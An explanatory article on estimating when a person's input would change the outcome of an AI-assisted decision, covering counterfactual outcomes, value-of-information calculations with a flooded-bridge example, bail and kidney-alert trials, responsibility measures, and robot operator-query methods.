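# Estimating when a human's intervention would change the outcome of an AI-assisted decision

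## What does it mean for a person's input to change the outcome?

An AI system can sometimes refer a decision to a person instead of acting alone. A robotaxi facing a blocked lane can send a question to a remote assistant, and a robot mapping a tunnel can ask its supervisor for a way round the debris. Such a referral is a *call*, and any information, choice or correction the person adds is *human input*. Calls take time and attention, so a system should make them selectively. To do that, it needs to predict in each case whether the person would make the result better, make it worse or leave it unchanged. Researchers in robotics, medicine, statistics and law work on this prediction, often under different names.

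### Two outcomes, four cases

For a task that either succeeds (1) or fails (0), Y0 is the outcome if the AI acts alone and Y1 is the outcome if it calls a person. Both refer to the same case at the same moment. Since the AI either calls or doesn't, only one outcome is ever observed, and the other is the *counterfactual outcome*. Y1 also depends on who answers and when. It may differ between a tired operator and a fresh one, or between a call made ten seconds before a collision and one made a minute before.

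| Case | Y0 (AI alone) | Y1 (person called) | If the AI acts alone | If the AI calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 0 | 1 | missed call | useful call |
| Spoiled | 1 | 0 | nothing lost | needless call, with harm |
| Right either way | 1 | 1 | nothing lost | needless call |
| Wrong either way | 0 | 0 | nothing lost | needless call |

A person's input changes the outcome only in the rescued and spoiled cases. In the other two, the task ends the same way even if the person works hard or does something quite different from what the AI would have done. A *missed call* occurs when the AI acts alone although human input would have improved the outcome. A *needless call* occurs when the AI calls a person whose input does not improve the outcome, which includes every row except the rescued cases.

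Medical statisticians use the same bookkeeping for drugs. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, write Y(1) and Y(0) for what would happen to one patient with and without treatment; put "call a person" in place of "give the drug" and their results carry over. One of them concerns averages. Calling leads to success in the rescued cases and in those that go right either way. Acting alone leads to success in the spoiled cases and, again, in those that go right either way. Subtract, and the shared group cancels:

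average effect of calling = P(rescued) − P(spoiled)

A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still change what happens to individual patients. Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The trial's averages would be the same in both cases.

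The difference matters to anyone who can choose case by case. In a second invented example from Mueller and Pearl, a drug raises men's survival from 21% to 49%. It saves 49% of the men and kills 21%, for a net gain of 28 points. A doctor who could recognise the men at risk, and withhold the drug from them alone, would bring survival to 70%. Estimating when a person's input will help is useful for the same reason. An operator who rescues many tasks and spoils nearly as many looks almost useless on average, but would be very valuable to a system that could predict when to ask for help.

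People disagree about whether a spoiled case should weigh more than a missed rescue. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses a medical rule under which a treatment's average benefit must exceed its probability of harm multiplied by a "harm aversion" coefficient. Critics object that this notion of harm treats doing nothing as the default. The objection has some force here too. "Spoiled" sounds worse than "not rescued" mainly because the table uses the AI acting alone as its baseline, and a hospital or a court might well use the person acting alone instead.

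The table also assumes that success is all-or-nothing and that everyone agrees on what it is. When success comes in degrees, such as square metres of tunnel explored, Y1 − Y0 can take many values and the four cases no longer have sharp boundaries. Disagreement among experts about the right answer is a harder problem. In *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), DARPA, which funds research for the US military, announced a programme on battlefield triage and similar decisions "where trusted decision-makers disagree". It planned to have triage professionals read responses without knowing whether a human or an algorithm had produced them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. This would measure the professionals' willingness to trust a decision-maker, but it couldn't sort cases into rescued and spoiled, because nobody has defined which outcomes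 count as successes.

### Disagreement, decision and result

People often confuse three events: the person disagrees with the AI, the decision changes, and the result changes. A study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, makes it possible to examine each separately. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. The scores are combined with some local rules to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the hearings, chosen at random.

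When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision disagreed with it in about 30% of cases. When the judge did see it, the two disagreed in about 25%, so seeing the recommendation moved decisions towards it by 5.6 percentage points. This is a net change, since some decisions may have moved the other way. To measure results, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at how often the judge misjudged whether a defendant released without bail would miss court dates or commit new crimes. Showing the judge the recommendation did not change this error rate. The 30% disagreement rate does not measure whether anybody was better off.

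A decision can change much more than this without changing the outcome. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, ran a trial covering 2,208 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For about half of them, a simple rule that compared blood tests sent an alert and some standard advice to the clinician's phone. Clinicians gave new intravenous fluids within two days to 82.6% of patients with alerts and 61.8% of those without, and exposure to a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys fell by more than half. However, there was no significant difference in kidney function over the following week or in deaths within 90 days, which were 38.2% with alerts and 37.5% without.

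(Here the machine prompted the person, which is the reverse of a call. The gap between decision and result is the same.)

Because the trial compares averages, it would show no effect if some patients were helped and others harmed in ways that cancelled out. The most natural reading is still that most of these patients would have fared the same either way, but there is some evidence that alerts can do harm. The review *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* found that most studies of such alerts saw no effect on deaths, but one trial recorded higher mortality at its non-teaching hospitals, and its investigators believed the effect was real.

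### What a rescue requires

If the AI alone would fail and some available choice would succeed, a rescue is possible, but five things have to happen. The AI must call the person in time. The person must see the problem, choose something other than what the AI would have done, and choose something better. The new choice must then take effect.

Suppose each of the five steps happens 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the person rescues the outcome in about 59% of the cases where a rescue was possible. The rest go wrong anyway. The 90% is illustrative, but whenever every step can fail, the chance of them all happening is lower than the chance of any one step. To get nine rescues out of ten, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. If four steps stay at 90% and one drops to 50%, the total falls to about 33%,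 whichever step it is.

Each step can fail in its own way. Time can run out even when everyone cooperates. During a shooting, an officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a driverless Waymo, and nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to disengage its driving system and move it into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Seeing the problem depends on attention, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fleet supervisor whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last step fails when the supervisor has what the same paper calls a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to influence the system, for example because a stop button doesn't work or because the organisation ignores the supervisor's actions by default.

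Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight: the power to affect the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises a NATO working group's five conditions for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. These conditions overlap heavily with the steps to a rescue, but the NATO list leaves out "chooses better". A person may meet all five NATO conditions and still judge the case no better than the machine does, so their control does not improve the outcome.

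When the AI calls a person promptly and their choice takes effect at once, they can correct a wrong decision, but they can also replace a right decision with a wrong one. Waymo guards against this by letting its software overrule the remote agents. A company statement quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* says they "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject". The drawback is that the software can also reject advice that would have corrected its mistake.

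### Why the AI's own uncertainty is a different quantity

Whether to call a person should depend on the difference between Y1, the outcome with their input, and Y0, the outcome without it. The obvious rule is to call a person whenever the AI is unsure. This is a decent rule of thumb, but the AI's uncertainty concerns only Y0, so it doesn't indicate whether the person would do better.

The AI's uncertainty can be a poor guide to whether a person's input would help. In a made-up example, the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred image, and a person who sees the same blur has a 55% chance. On a sharp but unusual image, the AI has a 95% chance and the person has a 99% chance. A rule that asks the person only when the AI is unsure would ask about the blurred image, lowering accuracy by five percentage points, and miss a four-point gain on the sharp one.

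Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the retina that both doctors and an algorithm had graded for diabetic eye disease. They ranked the photographs by the expected human error minus the expected algorithmic error on each one. Doctors working alone erred on roughly 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm alone on 4%, so judging by averages, the algorithm should have graded them all. But the best division of the work, which still sent some photographs to doctors, reduced the error to roughly 3.5%. Part of that gain came from having several doctors look at each remaining photograph, not just from choosing the right cases. Assigning photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but using separate estimates of the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors worked better.

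Robotics research has often not estimated what would happen with human help. *REALM* (2025) presents a method that chooses what help to request based on the spread of the actions a robot might take next. Its stated limitations include the assumptions that an uncertain robot needs human intervention and that the human can supply near-optimal input. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods in general for relying on the robot's competence, uncertainty or risk, or for assuming that human help is uniformly beneficial. Their exploring robot learns to predict its progress if left alone and its progress after an intervention. In practice, it asks mostly when the first prediction is low, and more often when the second is high.

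Even this is not quite Y1 − Y0. The robot's training data count an intervention as helpful if the explored area grew afterwards, but the area might have grown without it. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by replaying 40 simulated situations with and without the intervention. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with it on average, which is good evidence of an overall benefit. As with the drug, though, the average doesn't show how many of the 40 situations turned out worse with the intervention.

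### Two arrangements, and too few people

In the robot and robotaxi cases, the AI acts and may call a person. In the bail hearing, a person decides with AI advice. The judge is always present, so no call can be missed, but the judge can let a wrong recommendation stand or *override* a right one, which means replacing the AI's choice with another. Here Y0 is the outcome if the recommendation had taken effect automatically, and Y1 is the outcome when the person decides after seeing the recommendation.

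This second arrangement also adds another baseline, the person without advice, and the two comparisons can give different results. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, on both missed court dates and new violent crime. But showing the tool to the judge did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

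An AI that acts on its own and can call a person for help needs to estimate well whether that person's input would change the outcome, largely because each person may be responsible for many machines. A supervisor with one machine can watch it and step in at will. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. That is far too many to watch, so the cars have to contact the agents. A needless call occupies an agent whom another car may need at that moment, and that car can then go without help. Weighing this risk against the expected gain from asking is a problem in the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting on present knowledge.

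## How is the value of asking a person calculated?

Learning something before a decision is worthwhile if it might change the decision for the better. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned this idea into a calculation for statistical samples in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treated the value of information as the price someone should pay to learn it before acting. The same calculation works when an AI system gets the information by asking a person.

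### Acting now and acting after an answer

The calculation starts from a list of possible actions and a list of possible states of the world. Each state has a probability, and each combination of action and state has a *utility*, a number for how good the result would be. The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility across the states, weighted by their probabilities. An AI that acts now takes the action with the highest expected utility:

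value of acting now = max over actions of Σ P(state) × utility(action, state)

An AI that asks first will get one of several possible answers. Each answer would change the probabilities, and perhaps also which action is best. The AI doesn't know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them:

value of asking first = Σ P(answer) × [max over actions of Σ P(state | answer) × utility(action, state)]

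The value of information is the second quantity minus the first. The *net value of asking* is the value of information minus the losses from using the person's time, delaying the decision and interrupting them. The AI should ask the person when this net value is above zero.

*Perfect information* is an answer that always reveals the true state, while imperfect information is sometimes wrong. No answer about the state can be worth more than perfect information, so if calling a person costs more than perfect information would be worth, the AI can skip the call without knowing anything about that person.

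### A vehicle at a bridge

A delivery vehicle reaches a bridge after a flood. Crossing has a utility of 100 if the bridge is intact and 0 if it is broken, while a detour has a utility of 60 either way. The vehicle's software estimates a 0.7 chance that the bridge is intact. Crossing therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70, against 60 for the detour, so the vehicle would cross if it decided alone.

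Suppose someone at the bridge could tell the vehicle for certain whether to cross. Then 70% of the time it would cross and score 100, and 30% of the time it would detour and score 60, for an average of 88. Perfect information is worth 88 − 70 = 18.

Now suppose the observer is right only 80% of the time, whichever state the bridge is in. There are four possible combinations:

| | Observer says "intact" | Observer says "broken" |
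|---|---|---|
| Bridge is intact | 56% | 14% |
| Bridge is broken | 6% | 24% |

If the observer says "intact", the chance that the bridge is intact rises to 56/62, or about 90%, and the vehicle crosses as it would have anyway. If the observer says "broken", the chance falls to 14/38, or about 37%. Crossing is then worth only 37, so the vehicle detours.

The vehicle changes its route only if the person answers "broken". There is a 24% chance that the person gives this answer and the bridge is broken, in which case the vehicle gains 60 by avoiding it. There is also a 14% chance that the person gives this answer but the bridge is fine, in which case the vehicle loses 40 by going round. The value of asking is 0.24 × 60 − 0.14 × 40 = 8.8.

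The person rescues the result in 24% of cases and spoils it in 14%, and the calculation now includes the size of each gain or loss. The 76% of calls that don't improve the result are needless, and some of them do harm. The calls are still worth making if the burden of asking is small enough. A designer who tried to eliminate all needless calls would give up 8.8 points per bridge.

For an observer with accuracy q, detouring whenever they say "broken" changes the expected score by 0.3q × 60 − 0.7(1 − q) × 40, or 46q − 28. The change is zero at an accuracy of about 61%.

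| Observer's accuracy | Answer improves the result | Answer worsens the result | Value of information | Net value if a call costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 18 | 13 |
| 80% | 24% | 14% | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 65% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 1.9 | −3.1 |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0 | −5 |

Asking the 65% observer makes the result worse more often than better, but it still has some value because the average improvement is larger than the average loss. Asking the 60% observer has no value. Even after that observer says "broken", the bridge has a 61% chance of being intact, so crossing is still better than the detour and the vehicle crosses either way. If each call reduces the payoff by 5, an observer must be about 72% accurate for asking to break even, so the 80% observer is worth asking and the 65% observer isn't.

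The penalty for asking is often harder to estimate than a flat 5. If waiting for the answer reduced every score by a tenth, the 80% observer would bring the vehicle's average to 70.9 instead of 78.8, eliminating nearly all of the benefit. If the call keeps the observer from answering another vehicle's question worth 18, the two vehicles together lose 9.2.

The calculation also requires the person's accuracy in each state, because two people with the same overall accuracy can differ in value. Someone who says "intact" about every bridge is right 70% of the time, but their answer is worthless because it never changes. An observer who is right about 70% of intact bridges and 70% of broken ones is worth 4.2.

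### Obeying an answer and weighing it

So far the vehicle has weighed the observer's answer against the information it already had. A simpler design would do whatever the observer says. With the 80% observer, the two designs behave identically. With the 60% observer, the obedient vehicle detours whenever the observer says "broken", which lowers its expected score from 70 to 69.6, while the vehicle that weighs the answer still expects 70. If the observer were tossing a coin, the obedient vehicle's expected score would fall by 5 points.

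The formula is reliable only if the probabilities that go into it are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often things actually happen. A vehicle that treats the 60% observer as an 80% observer calculates a gain of 8.8 points but actually loses 0.4. The vehicle's own probability can also be wrong, whether it comes from a camera system or from a language model asked how sure it is. If 90% of the bridges it rates at 0.7 are actually intact, taking the 80% observer's advice to detour loses 2.4 points per call on average, because most of the warnings are false alarms.

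### When the answer is free

If asking a person takes no time, money or effort, and the AI weighs the answer correctly, asking never lowers the AI's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for information in general in a three-page note published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and lists several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Hosiasson's paper discusses a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on a Sunday when it may rain, which is much the same problem as the bridge.

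The 80% observer is enough to show how the proof works. Each entry below is the probability of an answer multiplied by the expected utility of taking a route after that answer.

| | "Intact" | "Broken" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Detour | 37.2 | 22.8 | 60 |
| Better of the two | 56 | 22.8 | 78.8 |

A vehicle that acts now has to pick one row, so the best total it can get is 70. If it asks first, it can pick the best entry in each column, and those entries never add up to less than the best row's total. The two totals are equal only if one row is at least as good as the others in every column, in which case no answer gives the vehicle a reason to change its route.

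The theorem is about expectations, so a free answer can still mislead, as the observer's does 14% of the time. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, which would cover an operator who says "probably broken, but it's hard to see".

It rests on several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow spell out in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must not use up money, time or opportunities, and making it must not affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. Whoever asks must maximise expected utility, update their probabilities by the standard rule, and know in advance that they will.

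Real calls to people almost always violate the first assumption. According to Wheeler, a standard Bayesian reply is that supposed exceptions to the theorem hide a cost of learning, and that the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off once this cost is included. The net value of asking expresses that trade-off. The second assumption fails if the river is still rising while the vehicle waits for an answer.

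The assumptions about how the listener reasons are harder to fix with a cost term. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing that free information can do harm when people take signals at face value, forget things or think wishfully. The obedient vehicle takes the observer's answer at face value and does worse than if it had never asked.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can harm even someone with none of these faults. Their example is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A person who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one step. Bets on "odd" and "even" cost 60 cents each and pay a dollar. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the person bets on "even" and loses. The same happens at every position, so the person would have done better not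 to look.

The example depends on all three positions seeming equally likely after the glance. Ahmed and Salow discuss the objection that looking would be worthwhile if the middle one seemed much more likely than the others. A designer of systems that call people probably has more to fear from answers taken at face value. But Ahmed and Salow's advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question" is useful in both cases, because a call that can't change what the AI does next isn't worth even a little time or effort.

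Free advice from an AI can make a person's decisions worse even if the person is perfectly rational. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives AI advice and then chooses how much more information to gather, which takes effort. The advice can change how much they gather in a way that lowers the quality of the final decision. For example, a loan officer might stop checking an application once the AI has approved it. This is consistent with Good's result, because the loan officer is no worse off once the saved effort is counted, but the bank, which cares about the loan, may well be worse off.

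### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to value

Uncertainty can be a poor guide to when an AI should call a person, even if that person is never wrong. Suppose the detour at the bridge scores 95 instead of 60, and the bridge is equally likely to be intact or broken, so the vehicle is as uncertain about the bridge as it can be. On its own, it would take the detour and score 95. Perfect information would raise its average score only to 97.5, so the answer is worth 2.5, and a call that lowers the score by 5 isn't worth making.

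In the original example the vehicle was less uncertain, at 70%, and perfect information was worth 18. The difference comes from the detour, because learning the truth can't add much when a safe option is nearly as good as the best possible result.

Higher confidence can even make information more valuable. If the vehicle with the good detour were 95% sure that the bridge was intact, perfect information would be worth 4.75, almost twice as much as at even odds. Crossing and detouring would then both have an expected utility of 95, and with two options, perfect information is most valuable when their expected utilities are equal. A rule that called a person whenever the AI's confidence fell below some threshold could therefore call one at 50% but not at 95%, where the information is worth more.

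An imperfect observer is worth even less here. At even odds, an observer who is right 80% of the time has no value, because even after they say "intact", crossing is worth 80 and the detour is still worth 95. They would have to be right more than 95% of the time to change the route.

### A person's share in the outcome

Another approach uses uncertainty to measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, build their measure on *entropy*, which is 0 for something certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss:

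human share = entropy(final action, given the automation) / entropy(final action)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains after accounting for everything the automation measured, calculated and recommended. The human share is 0 if the automation's output is enough to predict the final action, and 1 if the final action is statistically independent of that output.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision on whether to engage. They assume that the operator is rational and values outcomes the same way the designers do. When the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each engagement or can only abort it. It rises if the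 operator and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, since the operator then has reason to rely less on the machine.

The measure is useful for identifying an operator whose presence is a formality, but it doesn't show whether the operator improves anything. If a vehicle rates every bridge at 0.7 and always obeys the observer, its route depends entirely on the observer's answer, so the human share is 100%. The share is the same with the 80% observer, who adds 8.8 points, and the 60% observer, who subtracts 0.4, and it would be the same with an observer who tossed a coin.

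A laboratory experiment found the same gap between share and benefit. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed what an automated classifier had concluded. Douer and Meyer controlled how well the rectangles and the classifier could each separate good items from bad, measured as sensitivity, where 0 means no ability. For one group, the rectangles allowed a sensitivity of only 1.0, while the classifier's was 2.3. The best strategy would have given these students a 12% share in the decisions. They took 46%, and the sensitivity of students and classifier together was 2.0, so the students would have done better by following the light alone.

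Other students used the same classifier but saw clearer rectangles, which allowed a sensitivity of 2.3. They took an even larger share, 60%, and reached a sensitivity of 2.6, higher than the classifier's alone. They did better with a larger share because the clearer rectangles gave them more to contribute.

Calculating the share requires only the distributions of the automation's outputs and the final actions, not a record of which actions were right. This makes it convenient, but it also means an AI can't use the share to decide whether to ask a person. The share is better suited to working out who contributed what. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) develops versions for investigating past events, including two that apply to a single interaction.

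### When the person and the AI share evidence

The bridge calculation treats the observer's answer as fresh evidence. Often it is partly stale, because the person and the AI have looked at the same things. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what follows from this. They write A for the AI's signal and H for what the person knows. The value v of a signal is the most that it could reduce the expected loss, compared with the best decision made without any signal. What the AI adds for someone who already knows H is

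v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

where v(A, H) is the joint value of the two signals. Amin and colleagues study an AI that advises a person. For an AI that is deciding whether to call one, the roles swap, and the value of the call is v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A).

A doctor's and an AI's signals can be worth much more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one signal is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either signal alone may have almost no value. If both are positive, the chance is 83.1%. This increase depends on the doctor and the AI making their mistakes independently. If both have read the same X-ray, the second opinion adds almost nothing.

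Someone who combines the signals perfectly gains v(A | H) from the AI. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that the gain a person actually gets is v(A | H) minus a penalty for using the AI's signal badly. When the penalty is larger than v(A | H), the person does worse with the AI than without it.

One way to incur the penalty is *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. A doctor may count a shadow on an X-ray twice, once on seeing it and again on hearing that the AI suspects disease because of it. In the model, the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. The AI's advice always helps a person who neglects correlation if the overlap is below one half, but above that, advice from a weak AI makes that person's decisions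 worse.

A numerical example using their formulas shows the size of the effect. A source's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose the person's background knowledge and their evidence about the case each have a precision of 1, and the AI has a precision of 0.5. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error is 0.5. If a quarter of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, its advice reduces the error to 0.44. If three quarters overlap, the advice raises the error to 0.52, although a person who allowed for the overlap would have reduced it to 0.49. At that level of overlap, the AI's precision has to exceed 1 before its advice helps a person who ignores the overlap, and by then the AI does better alone.

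Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it eventually does better alone than when advising a person who neglects correlation. The conclusion depends on people never learning to correct the mistake. In the same model, a person who combines the signals perfectly always adds something. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves measuring overlap in real work to future research.

An AI that consults a person can also double-count evidence. If a remote operator judges the bridge from the vehicle's own camera feed, their approval may be based on the same images that produced the vehicle's estimate of 0.7. A vehicle that treats that approval as independent evidence will cross with too much confidence. Someone on the riverbank can see the underside of the bridge, so their answer may be worth much more, even if they are no better at judging bridges.

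## When should a robot on a mission call its operator?

The vehicle at the bridge makes only one decision, but a robot on a mission makes many, and each affects the choices it faces next. A wrong turn matters little if the robot can reverse out of it, but much more if the tunnel has collapsed behind it. The operator may also be busy and may answer too late.

### Planning over many steps

Researchers usually describe a mission as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for reaching each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

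The value of a policy is the total reward that the robot can expect from following it, usually with a discount for later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Under the best policy,

value of a state = max over actions of Σ P(next state) × (reward + discount factor × value of next state)

This is the bridge calculation repeated at every step, with the value of the next state added to the immediate reward. Each state's value depends on the values of other states, so a typical algorithm starts with rough guesses and recalculates until the values barely change.

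If a robot doesn't know all the probabilities or rewards, it can consider many possible decision processes and assign each a probability. An answer from the operator makes some of these processes more likely and others less likely.

### The gain from one question

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, work out what a question is worth to such a robot. They define the gain from an answer as

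gain = value of the new policy − value of the old policy

and calculate both values using what the robot believes after the answer. Suppose a rover thinks its planned route is worth 10 and an alternative is worth 5. The operator reveals that the planned route is worth only 2, so the rover switches. Its expectations have fallen from 10 to 5, which makes the call look harmful. But without the call, the rover would have taken a route worth 2, so the gain is 5 − 2 = 3.

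The average gain over all the possible answers is the *expected myopic gain*. The robot subtracts the cost of asking from each question's expected gain, picks the question with the highest result, and asks it if that result is above zero.

The method is "myopic" because it assumes that the robot will ask one question now and never change its policy again. Cohn and colleagues show that it picks the best question when that assumption holds. They also assume that the operator is right, so the robot, like the obedient vehicle at the bridge, accepts answers that contradict its own experience.

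Cohn and colleagues tested the method on two small problems with a simulated operator who always answered correctly. In one, a robot makes two moves through a branching tree and ends in one of four places, worth 0.4, 1, 0 and 0. In the other, it crosses a grid of nine squares, some of which carry penalties. In the tests below, the robot could ask the operator how likely a particular action was to lead to each possible next state.

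| How the question was chosen | Average gain, tree | Average gain, grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0137 | 0.382 |
| By expected myopic gain | 0.0202 | 0.715 |
| Best single question, chosen with hindsight | 0.0203 | 0.740 |
| Best question for each trial, chosen with hindsight | 0.0473 | 3.12 |

For the tree, the robot predicted an average gain of 0.0212, about 5% more than the 0.0202 it obtained. Cohn and colleagues could check this because a simulator can run the same world with and without the question. However, they drew the simulated worlds from the same distribution the robot used for its prediction, so the close match confirms the calculation, but a robot with mistaken beliefs about the world could do much worse.

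The method for choosing one question also worked well when the robot could ask two. Cohn and colleagues had the robot choose the first question by expected myopic gain, hear the answer, and choose the second the same way. This beat the best fixed pair of questions in two of four tests and came within 7% of it in the other two. Choosing one question at a time ignores how the first might make the second more useful, but it lets the robot use the first answer when choosing the second question.

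Waiting to ask can also help. At the start of the tree, the most useful question concerns the branch with the reward of 1, but the robot has only an even chance of ending up there. If it moves first, it can ask about the branch it is on. Cohn and colleagues turned this into a rule that if no possible answer would change the robot's next action, it should act now and reconsider the question at the next step. In the grid, the rule raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869. For questions about rewards instead of probabilities, it made no difference.

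The rule works best when the operator answers immediately. A robot that asks which way to turn only when it reaches a junction may have to wait there until someone is free.

### Seeking gain or reducing uncertainty

A robot could instead ask about what it is least sure of. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compared the two approaches for questions of the form "what would you do here?" The robot knew how its actions would affect the world but not what the operator wanted. One method chose the question with the highest expected myopic gain. The other, called Active Sampling, asked about the state where the robot was most uncertain which action the operator would prefer. The "operator" was a policy calculated by a computer, and no people took part.

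In the first test, the robot moved around a grid of 441 squares containing two regions, each of which could be a goal or a hazard. It could ask up to five questions. The results depended on how heavily the robot discounted later rewards:

- With a discount factor of 0.2, only rewards near the start mattered. Active Sampling asked about distant squares anyway and did little better than random questions, while the gain-seeking method did clearly better.
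- With a factor of 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions.
- With a factor of 0.999, the gain-seeking method was ahead again. The robot would spend so long near the goal that a brush with a hazard on the way hardly mattered, so it asked mostly about the area around the goal.

Active Sampling's one large advantage is speed. In a second test, a simulated car had to learn which of 1,000 possible sets of driving preferences its operator held. Active Sampling evaluated each question about 200 times faster than the gain-seeking method, and it found better questions when the car had less than about three seconds to choose. A combination of the two did at least as well as either method at every time limit. It used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then calculated the expected gain for as many of the top ones as time allowed.

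Uncertainty is useful for quickly shortlisting states where the robot might call its operator. It is a poor basis for the final choice because it doesn't reflect whether the robot will reach a given state or how serious a mistake there would be.

### Information that would arrive anyway

A robot that doesn't call may still learn the answer later from its own sensors or from another machine. Expected myopic gain ignores this, so it can overvalue a call. When Cohn and colleagues gave the robot in the tree one extra piece of random information after its question, the question added only 0.0164 to its score. With two extra pieces, it added 0.0121. The robot still estimated the gain at 0.0212, so if asking took 0.015 off its score, it would have asked in both cases, and with two extra pieces its score would have been lower overall than if it hadn't asked.

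Sarne and Grosz (2007), in *Estimating Information Value in Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning Systems*, build later learning into the comparison. They worked on software assistants that manage schedules for military units and emergency teams. Each assistant works for one person, such as a unit commander, who may know how a task is going to turn out because of the weather or something overheard on the radio. The assistant doesn't know what the commander knows, so it goes through every possible outcome of the task:

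1. It supposes one outcome, for example that the task will take 20 minutes and fail.
2. A scheduling program finds the best plan if the assistant learns this now.
3. The program finds the best plan if the assistant learns it only when the task ends. Anything due to start before then has to stay as it was.
4. The assistant subtracts the second plan's score from the first and multiplies the difference by the probability of the outcome.

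The sum over all outcomes is the value of the information. Step 3 also accounts for what the assistant can infer while it waits. If a task is equally likely to take 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes and hasn't finished after 10, each of the other three durations now has a probability of one third, and the assistant can adjust the plan.

In a made-up example, a crew has a 20% chance of failing to clear a road. If the assistant learns of the failure in advance, it can send a convoy another way and score 10. If it finds out only when the crew gives up, the convoy is stuck and the best remaining plan scores 4. No other outcome would change the plan, so knowing the outcome in advance raises the expected score by 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. If there is a 50% chance that the commander knows the outcome, asking raises the expected score by 0.6, so the assistant should call only if the interruption would lower the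 score by less than that.

A task with five possible levels of quality and three possible durations requires 33 runs of the scheduling program. Sarne and Grosz reduced this number by first checking whether each outcome would change the plan, and doing the second calculation only when it would. They also had the assistant skip many of the outcomes that don't change the plan, since these tend to be next to each other. In tests on 2,093 scheduling problems, the faster method needed only 23% more runs than the theoretical minimum when tasks had nine levels of quality.

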